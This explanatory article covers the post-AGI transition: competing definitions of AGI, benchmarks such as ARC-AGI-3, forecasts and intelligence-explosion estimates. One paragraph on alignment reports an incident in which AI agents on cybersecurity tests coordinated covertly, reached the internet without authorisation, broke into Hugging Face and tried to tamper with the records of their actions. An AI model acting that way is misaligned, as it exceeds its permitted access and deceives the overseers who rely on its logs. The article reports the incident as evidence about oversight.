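# The post-AGI transition: what the phrase means and why some organisations plan for it

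## What does "post-AGI transition" mean?

The post-AGI transition is the period of change from a world that depends on human cognitive labour to one in which artificial intelligence (AI) can supply most of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about where that threshold lies, and according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people defining the term differently. Researchers at nonprofits, universities and AI companies now study what could happen to economies, governments and cultures during and after this change. They also rely on four other terms.

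### Superintelligence, alignment, intelligence explosion, lock-in

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. A chess program that beats the world champion doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines a superintelligence as more capable than a large organisation of humans. So an AGI might do the job of a good chemist at a pharmaceutical company, while a superintelligence would outperform the whole company, including its lawyers and the people who design its drug trials.

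Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its designers or users intend. This is difficult because a system can follow the wording of an instruction and still defeat its purpose. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, repeats the researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI that is told to keep humans "safe and happy" and might seal them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. More intelligence doesn't fix this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so Armstrong's machine could understand what people had wanted and still have no reason to do it.

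An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs once AI does much of the research that improves AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) have in mind an acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. For example, suppose a company's AI researchers find a way to run its models with half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so they find the next saving sooner, and so on. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or dies out depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

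Lock-in is a state in which a value, an institution or a distribution of power becomes very hard to change. Dictatorship is the usual example. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and tax collectors, any of whom can refuse an order. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce the human cooperation that someone needs to seize or hold power. An automated army would not mutiny unless it was misaligned. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* puts preventing "post-AGI autocracy" first on its list of priorities, on the grounds that human labour would soon lose its value and that those who could pay for the most computing would control the greatest cognitive abilities. Lock-in can also preserve good things, such as a ban on slavery that no later government could undo.

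### One phrase, three periods

People use "the transition" for the run-up to AGI, for the years of upheaval after it arrives, and for the move into whatever settled state follows. They rarely say which they mean, though the practical advice differs a lot depending on the meaning.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI uses "transition" in two senses. The first is the period leading up to AGI. OpenAI wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", and planned to release successively more powerful systems so that people could see what the systems did, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. The second transition ends with superintelligence. OpenAI describes "successfully transitioning to a world with superintelligence" as perhaps the most important project in human history. It expected progress to continue after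 the first AGI, so this longer transition includes years in which AGI already exists. Careful product releases might help a society get used to AGI, but it is much less clear that they would help against an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, a danger OpenAI raises in the same document.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the Oxford nonprofit Forethought, is mostly concerned with the upheaval. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he urges the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, to take on the mission of "making the transition to a post-AGI society go well". Much of the work he lists falls outside what people normally call AI safety, including AI-enabled coups, persuasion strong enough to damage public reasoning, the rights of AI systems, and the governance of space. He compares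 this mission to that of the Enlightenment thinkers, who helped establish the social and institutional framework of the modern era, and wants people to start on a framework for the next era.

The upheaval is expected because of the speed of change. Forethought's *About us* predicts "a century's worth of progress compressed into years" once AI can substitute for human researchers. Other writers use the phrase for the same turbulent period. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* refers to the "fast-moving events of the AGI transition". An opinion piece for the Thomson Reuters Foundation distinguishes the transition from the period after it, saying that the transition could be brutal for people who lose their jobs, even if it leads to a paradise of plenty.

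David Duvenaud of the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto and his colleagues convened the first of a series of workshops on the settled state in July 2025. In their call for participants, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), they hoped to learn "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". An equilibrium here is an arrangement of society that tends to persist once people reach it. Some attractive arrangements might not persist. For example, a tax on AI companies might give every citizen a generous income. But if citizens no longer have labour to withhold and the companies hold nearly all the economic power, the companies may eventually get the tax repealed.

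The 2025 organisers also raised the question of whether future civilisations have several "basins of attraction", like valleys in a landscape where a ball that rolls into one stays there. If there are several, choices during the upheaval could decide which one humanity ends up in, and lock-in is a serious worry. If there is only one, planners can perhaps make the transition safer or more comfortable but can't change where it ends. In the call for the third workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), the organisers kept the same focus ("What good stable states might we hope to reach") and added a blunter political question about how political systems can adapt to a world in which humans are "no longer necessary".

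The boundaries between these periods are blurry. Genewein and colleagues doubt that the arrival of human-level AGI will bring a single step change. If capability rises continuously, some occupations could be upended years before any system counts as AGI, and nobody could say exactly when the run-up ended.

### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good described the core of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was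 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good's argument relied far too much on its half-sentence proviso about docility. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) answered that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In an aside, he also repeated Eric Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments with such powers might decide they no longer needed citizens. That remark is very close to the political question that the workshop organisers posed in 2026.

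Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. In Brundage's summary, Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic by default, and that a single project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to impose its goals on the whole world. Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage. Much of the book deals with how to control a superintelligence. Brundage found the closing chapters on society lucid but abstract, with few concrete suggestions for action.

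Ten years later, in *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considered the opposite case, in which the "transition to the machine intelligence era" has gone well, people have solved nearly every practical problem, and they have to find something to live for. The earlier book is about whether the arrival of superintelligence kills everyone. Neither book covers much of the politics and economics of getting from that arrival to the good life, which is the subject of most post-AGI work now. By April 2025 Google DeepMind was using the phrase in a job title, *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*. The advertisement sought someone to study "what comes after" AGI, including its effect on the foundations of human society.

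### Post-work, post-scarcity and the singularity

"Post-AGI" describes what machines can do. "Post-work" and "post-scarcity" describe how people live, and neither follows automatically from the machines.

In a post-work society, machines do virtually all the jobs. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left for humans?*, in its account of Bostrom's book, describes a post-scarcity society as one where technology can do all economically valuable work at near-zero cost. A country could have AGI and still keep people in jobs by law, which would make it post-AGI but not post-work. If instead a few owners kept everything the machines produced, most people would have neither work nor plenty. Anyone who assumes that AGI brings abundance for all has skipped the question of distribution, which is a large part of what the planners argue about.

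Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, describes a further condition that Bostrom calls "post-instrumental", in which AI could do almost anything better than people can, including the things they do to improve themselves. For example, tiny robots could condition a person's muscles during sleep, leaving no practical reason to exercise. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and this wider loss of purpose "deep redundancy". Post-AGI planners worry mainly about shallow redundancy, because people without wages or political leverage have more urgent problems than a loss of purpose.

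Vinge defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Anyone who plans for a world after AGI has to reject at least part of that claim, because if no present model applies beyond that point, nobody can tell good preparation from bad. Vinge himself thought that people could still set the initial conditions. He compared the event to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, but admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

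### What the planners assume

Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) stated two assumptions in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, their call for a meeting in San Diego that December. One was that AI will transform the world sooner or later, and the other was that advanced AI will prove "controllable or alignable". They wanted participants to discuss what comes next if both are true.

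The claim that AI will eventually be transformative is fairly modest, because it sets no date, but people still dispute it. In 2015 Brundage quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, leaving computers about as smart as humans but with quicker access to knowledge. By 2026 Bengio had co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues, who hold that preliminary evidence makes an intelligence explosion possible. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since he said in 2015 that nobody knew enough to do more than guess, but his emphasis has changed considerably. Chan and colleagues still acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

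Some critics also distrust AI companies' motives. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a Post-AGI Research Scientist* relayed the complaint that talk of AGI is useful marketing for these companies and distracts from harm that their products already do. This is a reason to discount the companies' own forecasts, but it doesn't show whether AGI is coming. MacAskill, who doesn't sell AI products, also sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI will not arrive within ten years, and intends to reassess his present focus after five.

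Far more people would contest the assumption that advanced AI will be controllable or alignable. Vinge thought confinement impractical, and expected competition to favour more dangerous machines because strict rules would make a machine less able. Chan and colleagues report that reliably using AI systems to oversee other AI systems remains an unsolved problem, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. Their main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of its internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. Agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. None of this proves that alignment is impossible, but it makes it hard to treat the problem as solved.

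The organisers, however, assume alignment is solved only to find out which problems would remain. Someone who thinks alignment has even odds of being solved should expect those problems to matter in about half of the futures they consider. MacAskill concedes that his argument will look weak to a reader who thinks an AI takeover very probable, since for that reader almost nothing else matters. The disagreement is therefore about how much effort the remaining problems deserve now, and a person's answer depends largely on how likely they think a takeover is.

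The phrase "controllable or alignable" also covers two options with different risks. A controllable AI does what its operator tells it, which gives the operator a great deal of power and makes lock-in by a small group easier. An AI aligned with wider human interests might refuse to help such a group, but people would then have to trust its judgement about when to refuse.

Other planners start from different premises. The organisers of P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, held in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, told participants to set aside whether AGI will happen and to assume that it becomes widely available. Duvenaud and colleagues did not assume wide access, and Chan and colleagues worry that a few actors will have privileged or secret access to the best systems. A plan for keeping human scientists useful that assumes everyone has AGI may be of little help if only three companies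 have it.

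## What counts as AGI, and has it already arrived?

Some people think AGI is decades away and others think it is already here, often on the same evidence. The usual definition, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, allows both views because it doesn't specify which tasks count, which people the AI has to match, or whether the AI must already be doing the work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held under one family but not under three others. It couldn't be settled under the economic family, for lack of evidence that the systems could replace workers.

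Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, makes it much harder to deny that AGI has arrived.

### Economic value, and a contract that depended on it

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A direct test would list the jobs in an economy, weight them by value, and count the share in which an AI does better than the people who hold them, but there is no agreed way to do this. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Much valuable work is also physical, so a literal reading would require robots that can fix pipes and lift patients. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021 (*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing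 Progress on the Path to AGI*).

Morris and colleagues also point out that an AI creates economic value only once someone deploys it. If a system could do a radiologist's whole job but no regulator would license it, they would still count that ability, because they think the definition should depend only on what a system can do. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

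For several years a lot of money depended on the Charter's wording. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft contained a clause that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI created AGI. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the Charter. An early declaration of AGI would therefore have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

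In October 2025 the companies moved the final decision from OpenAI to an independent panel of experts, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the clause's history, quotes the new terms, under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would also continue until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). But Microsoft had by then secured its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so a declaration could no longer end all its rights to OpenAI's technology.

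OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause on 27 April 2026. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, but the payments are now capped and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence to the models through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*). There is no longer a panel, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI (Exame, *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação*, 2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had traded exclusivity for certainty, "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". Both companies had strong reasons to define AGI precisely, but they decided that fixed dates were safer. OpenAI launched Astra about four months later.

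### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to replace the single threshold for AGI with a scale. They sort systems by generality (narrow or general) and by performance (five levels above "No AI"). The examples below are theirs, and the last column gives their assessment from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
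| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None yet |

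From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. An AI's English prose, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults, which is a much higher bar than the whole population. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excellent chess can't make up for poor arithmetic and planning. The system must be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks.

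The other definitions are far apart on this scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that definition at Level 1. They think Level 2 fits most earlier ideas of AGI, and Genewein and colleagues also mean Level 2 by "AGI". The definition in OpenAI's Charter is at Level 4. A system could therefore be AGI by the definition that researchers at Google DeepMind use and still be two levels short of OpenAI's.

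Morris and colleagues offered no test for their scale. They left open which tasks a test should include and what share of them a system must pass, although they expected the share to be very high. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as a yes-or-no matter. The objection is fair because a system that handles forty occupations and one that handles four hundred would both count as "general".

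Three of the people behind the Levels scale have since helped design a test, described in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give an AI and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the AI beats on each faculty.

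Burnell and colleagues' sample would represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, a different comparison group from the one in the Levels scale. Most such adults can't program, so an AI that writes clumsy code would outperform the median person in this sample but do much worse than the median programmer. The test is still only a plan, and they found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so an AI may have seen the answers in training.

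### Ten abilities from psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) published AGI scores in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on which test results correlate. Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points, and 100% means AGI.

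| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

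The total doubled in two years, but neither model scored anything for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. A new employee whose boss corrects a mistake on Monday will normally remember the correction on Friday. Hendrycks and colleagues test for this, along with recall of stories, films and past events. The total is the sum of ten scores, so a system with perfect marks everywhere else but no such memory would reach only 90% and would not be AGI by this definition.

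Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, a judgement call that makes quick reactions and fast reading count for as much as reasoning. They also say that their definition concerns human-level AI and doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. A system that scores 57% could replace far more accountants than one that scores 95%.

Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests built for people may not measure the same thing in machines. A vocabulary test is a good guide to a person's general ability, because people mostly learn words by understanding what they read, but it shows much less about a program that has processed most of the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, but Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

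### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills on new tasks. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data, a developer can get a high score on almost any known task, and the score shows little about how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, just as efficiently.

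ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished. An AI that needs more actions than that has learned less efficiently than a typical successful player. Astra's result, covered below, depends on a technical detail that has caused a lot of confusion.

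### Transformative AI

A last kind of definition is based on AI's effects on the world rather than its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A set of narrow systems that ran laboratories and factories could meet this definition without being AGI. An AGI might transform very little if it were too expensive to use or if governments banned it.

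Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that generality alone isn't enough to change a society. A technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. (Some critics conclude that AGI isn't a milestone, since its effects depend on how it spreads.) This definition best fits the concerns of people who plan for the transition, but it's useless as a warning because nobody can confirm a revolution on this scale until much of it is over.

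### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and claimed that the model had saturated the test. ARC Prize confirmed that score but also published a second one, 62.7%, from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra played unfamiliar games with no memory of earlier turns except the notes it had chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories to fit its context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a July post about its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, had drawn attention to these features.

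Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this, including in its own coverage, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement.

It is less clear which score matters for the definition. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra falls well short of that. Burnell and colleagues would rather evaluate the whole system as people will use it, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is odd, like deciding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But if the question is whether Astra learns these games as efficiently as people do, the 99.9% run is the more natural comparison, because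 ARC Prize's human players kept their memories from one turn to the next. With that harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. However, ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the 99.9% run, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at about $13 per game.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

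The definitions give these verdicts on Astra:

| Definition | What would count | Verdict, early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone | Handling a wide range of topics and tasks | Yes |
| "Competent AGI" (Level 2) | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Plausible, with no agreed test |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Not shown |
| Ten psychological abilities | A total of 100% | Unknown, since the published scores stop at GPT-5 |
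| Learning efficiency | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Yes for the games in ARC-AGI-3, unknown beyond them |
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract | A ruling by the expert panel | None possible, since the clause is gone |
| Transformative AI | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Not yet |

The evidence on OpenAI's launch page does not show that Astra meets the Charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI claims state-of-the-art results in software engineering, science and professional work, which means that Astra beats other AI systems. It could still do worse than people at most of these jobs.

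The best case that AGI has arrived starts from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument that generality is the key property and that language models already had it in 2023. The models could discuss almost any subject, do many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality has to come with performance, so a system that can write code and do mathematics but often gets them wrong is not yet general enough.

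That reply was strong in 2023 but is weaker now. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have since proved a result about the equations of fluid flow, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is also evidence against the old complaint that these systems only repeat what they saw in training. They still fail at some things that people find easy. But Morris and colleagues concede that no individual person performs consistently across all tasks, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

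But the gaps in these systems may be more serious than the gaps in a person. A lawyer who can't draw still learns from her mistakes and remembers her clients. Hendrycks and colleagues found no long-term memory storage in either model they scored, and a worker without it would be hard to employ for anything that takes months. Genewein and colleagues, even after listing those achievements, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". It is also easier to show that a system isn't AGI at some level than to show that it is. Morris and colleagues note that a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A defender has to get the system through most of a broad test, and no such test exists yet.

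The two sides disagree mainly about whether one deep and lasting weakness disqualifies a system that is excellent at almost everything else. More benchmark results won't settle this, because it depends on what people choose "AGI" to mean. Anyone who thinks generality alone is enough can reasonably say that AGI is here. Under the stricter definitions, nobody has yet published the measurements that would support the claim for Astra, though researchers could make a few of them fairly soon, such as its score for long-term memory.

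### How the definition changes the forecast

People who forecast AGI have to pick a definition first, and the choice can move the date by decades. The forecasting site Metaculus runs two well-known questions. One asks when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive, meaning a single system that passes several tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old Atari video game. The other asks about the "first general AI system" and adds harder tests, such as having a robot assemble a complicated model car. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put the weakly general system at August 2028, and about 1,900 put the general one at October 2032, roughly four years later.

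*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its definition is far more demanding. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the Levels scale uses the much looser word "most". An AI that surpassed top lawyers, engineers and economists but was only an average hostage negotiator would not qualify.

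The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and even odds only at some later date. Quoting 2050 alone therefore overstates the panel's confidence.

Definitions don't explain all of the gap between 2028 and 2050, because different people answered the questions. An expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites gives a cleaner comparison. Its respondents put machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027, but they put even odds on the full automation of labour only at 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, full automation would presumably follow within a few years unless laws or customs prevented it. The experts may have expected a great deal of resistance, or they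 may not have noticed how far apart their answers to two similar questions were. Either way, the exact wording of the question is worth checking before relying on such a date.

All these forecasts predate Astra's release. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. In another 2026 publication, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, it said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a good reason to expect earlier dates in the next round, though it doesn't show how much earlier.

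### Can planners do without a definition?

Some planners think they can plan for AGI without settling on a definition. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, researchers at the policy institute RAND, propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, in which the United States would build resilience and try to avoid a war with China during the run-up to AGI. Mueller said in a 2026 RAND podcast that they are "not particularly wedded to a specific definition of AGI", because most of their argument applies to any advanced AI with similar capabilities, whether or not it is a single general system.

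Genewein and colleagues have a more theoretical reason for doing without an exact threshold. They take inspiration from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle set. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected performance on a task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks get more weight. Nobody can calculate this score exactly. Genewein and colleagues take it to mean that intelligence lies on a continuum. On this view, human-level AI is a rough region of the continuum, and they can study the route from there to superintelligence without saying precisely where the region begins.

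The claim holds up fairly well for RAND's main advice. Frelinger thinks much of the danger comes from expectations. If leaders in Washington believe that China is about to gain a permanent advantage, they may act rashly whether or not the Chinese system meets any definition of AGI. A country that can absorb surprises has less reason to panic, and RAND's advice would be good even if AGI never came.

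But Mueller's shorthand for AGI includes AI that can do "a lot of self-improvement with minimal human involvement", which none of the definitions above requires. A system at the median of skilled adults might be unable to improve itself much. There would then be less reason to fear a sudden, lasting lead, and that fear is a large part of what makes the race dangerous. If rash action depends on what leaders believe, careless claims about AGI are also dangerous. A company that announced AGI on the basis of one test score could cause the alarm that Frelinger and Mueller want to prevent.

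Definitions matter even more for any plan that has to start at a particular moment. If a government promises every citizen an income "once AGI arrives", someone must decide whether it has arrived, and the companies that would pay for the scheme have a financial reason to say it hasn't. Microsoft and OpenAI faced a smaller version of this problem, tried an expert panel, and abandoned the AGI trigger six months later. Planners could avoid the problem by tying the start to a measurable quantity, such as the share of national income that goes to wages.

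People preparing for AGI also need to know which capability their worry depends on. Morris and colleagues expect large-scale job losses to become a risk at around Level 3, and AI that deceives its operators and escapes their control to become a concern mainly at Levels 4 and 5. Someone working on unemployment insurance and someone working on AI takeover may both say they are preparing for AGI, but they are preparing for different systems and may have very different amounts of time to do it.

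## How fast could the change be?

The time people have to prepare also depends on how quickly the world changes once AI can do most research. When change is slow, people can learn from their mistakes. Cars spread over several decades, and governments added driving licences, traffic lights and seat-belt laws as deaths mounted. If cars had spread in five years, the roads would have filled up before governments had agreed on a driving test.

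In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this version, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

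The danger is that technology can speed up while people can't. If people also thought ten times faster, history would run the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times the speed, ten months' worth of new technology would arrive in that month.

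### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive as much technological progress in less than a decade as took place over the last hundred years. Their calculation starts with how fast research effort grows.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. Two trends increase it:

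- The computing hardware available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year.
- Models of a given ability become about 10 times cheaper to run each year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04.

Multiplied together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. That is annual growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the growth rate of human research.

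This growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but the effect is large once AI reaches parity, contributing as much as all human researchers combined. If each contributes one unit at parity, the total is 2. A year later, at these growth rates, humans contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, for a total of about 26. Research effort has grown 13-fold in a year, compared with 4% if humans were working alone.

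Technology would not advance 13 times as fast, though. With more researchers, more of them duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that the world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects with an equation from growth economics:

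g = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is total research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated research, so 100 times the effort makes progress only about 30 times faster, and the 13-fold rise in effort makes it about 7 times faster. The exponent 2.4 accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. Once the level of technology has doubled, the same research effort produces about a fifth of the earlier growth rate.

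The equation also gives the research effort needed to make a century of progress in a decade. Effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620-fold. So research effort must increase at least 600-fold over the decade, which is about one doubling a year.

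MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to exceed this by a wide margin. In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped companies from enlarging their training runs by the time AI reaches parity, and growth in hardware and efficiency has slowed by about 30%. AI research effort still grows 5-fold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. By the equation, that would produce more than 300 years of progress.

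Scaling also faces limits before parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before hitting power and other limits, probably well within ten years. The web edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that further scaling may bring less and less impressive results. If progress stalled before parity, the rest of the calculation would not apply until parity was reached.

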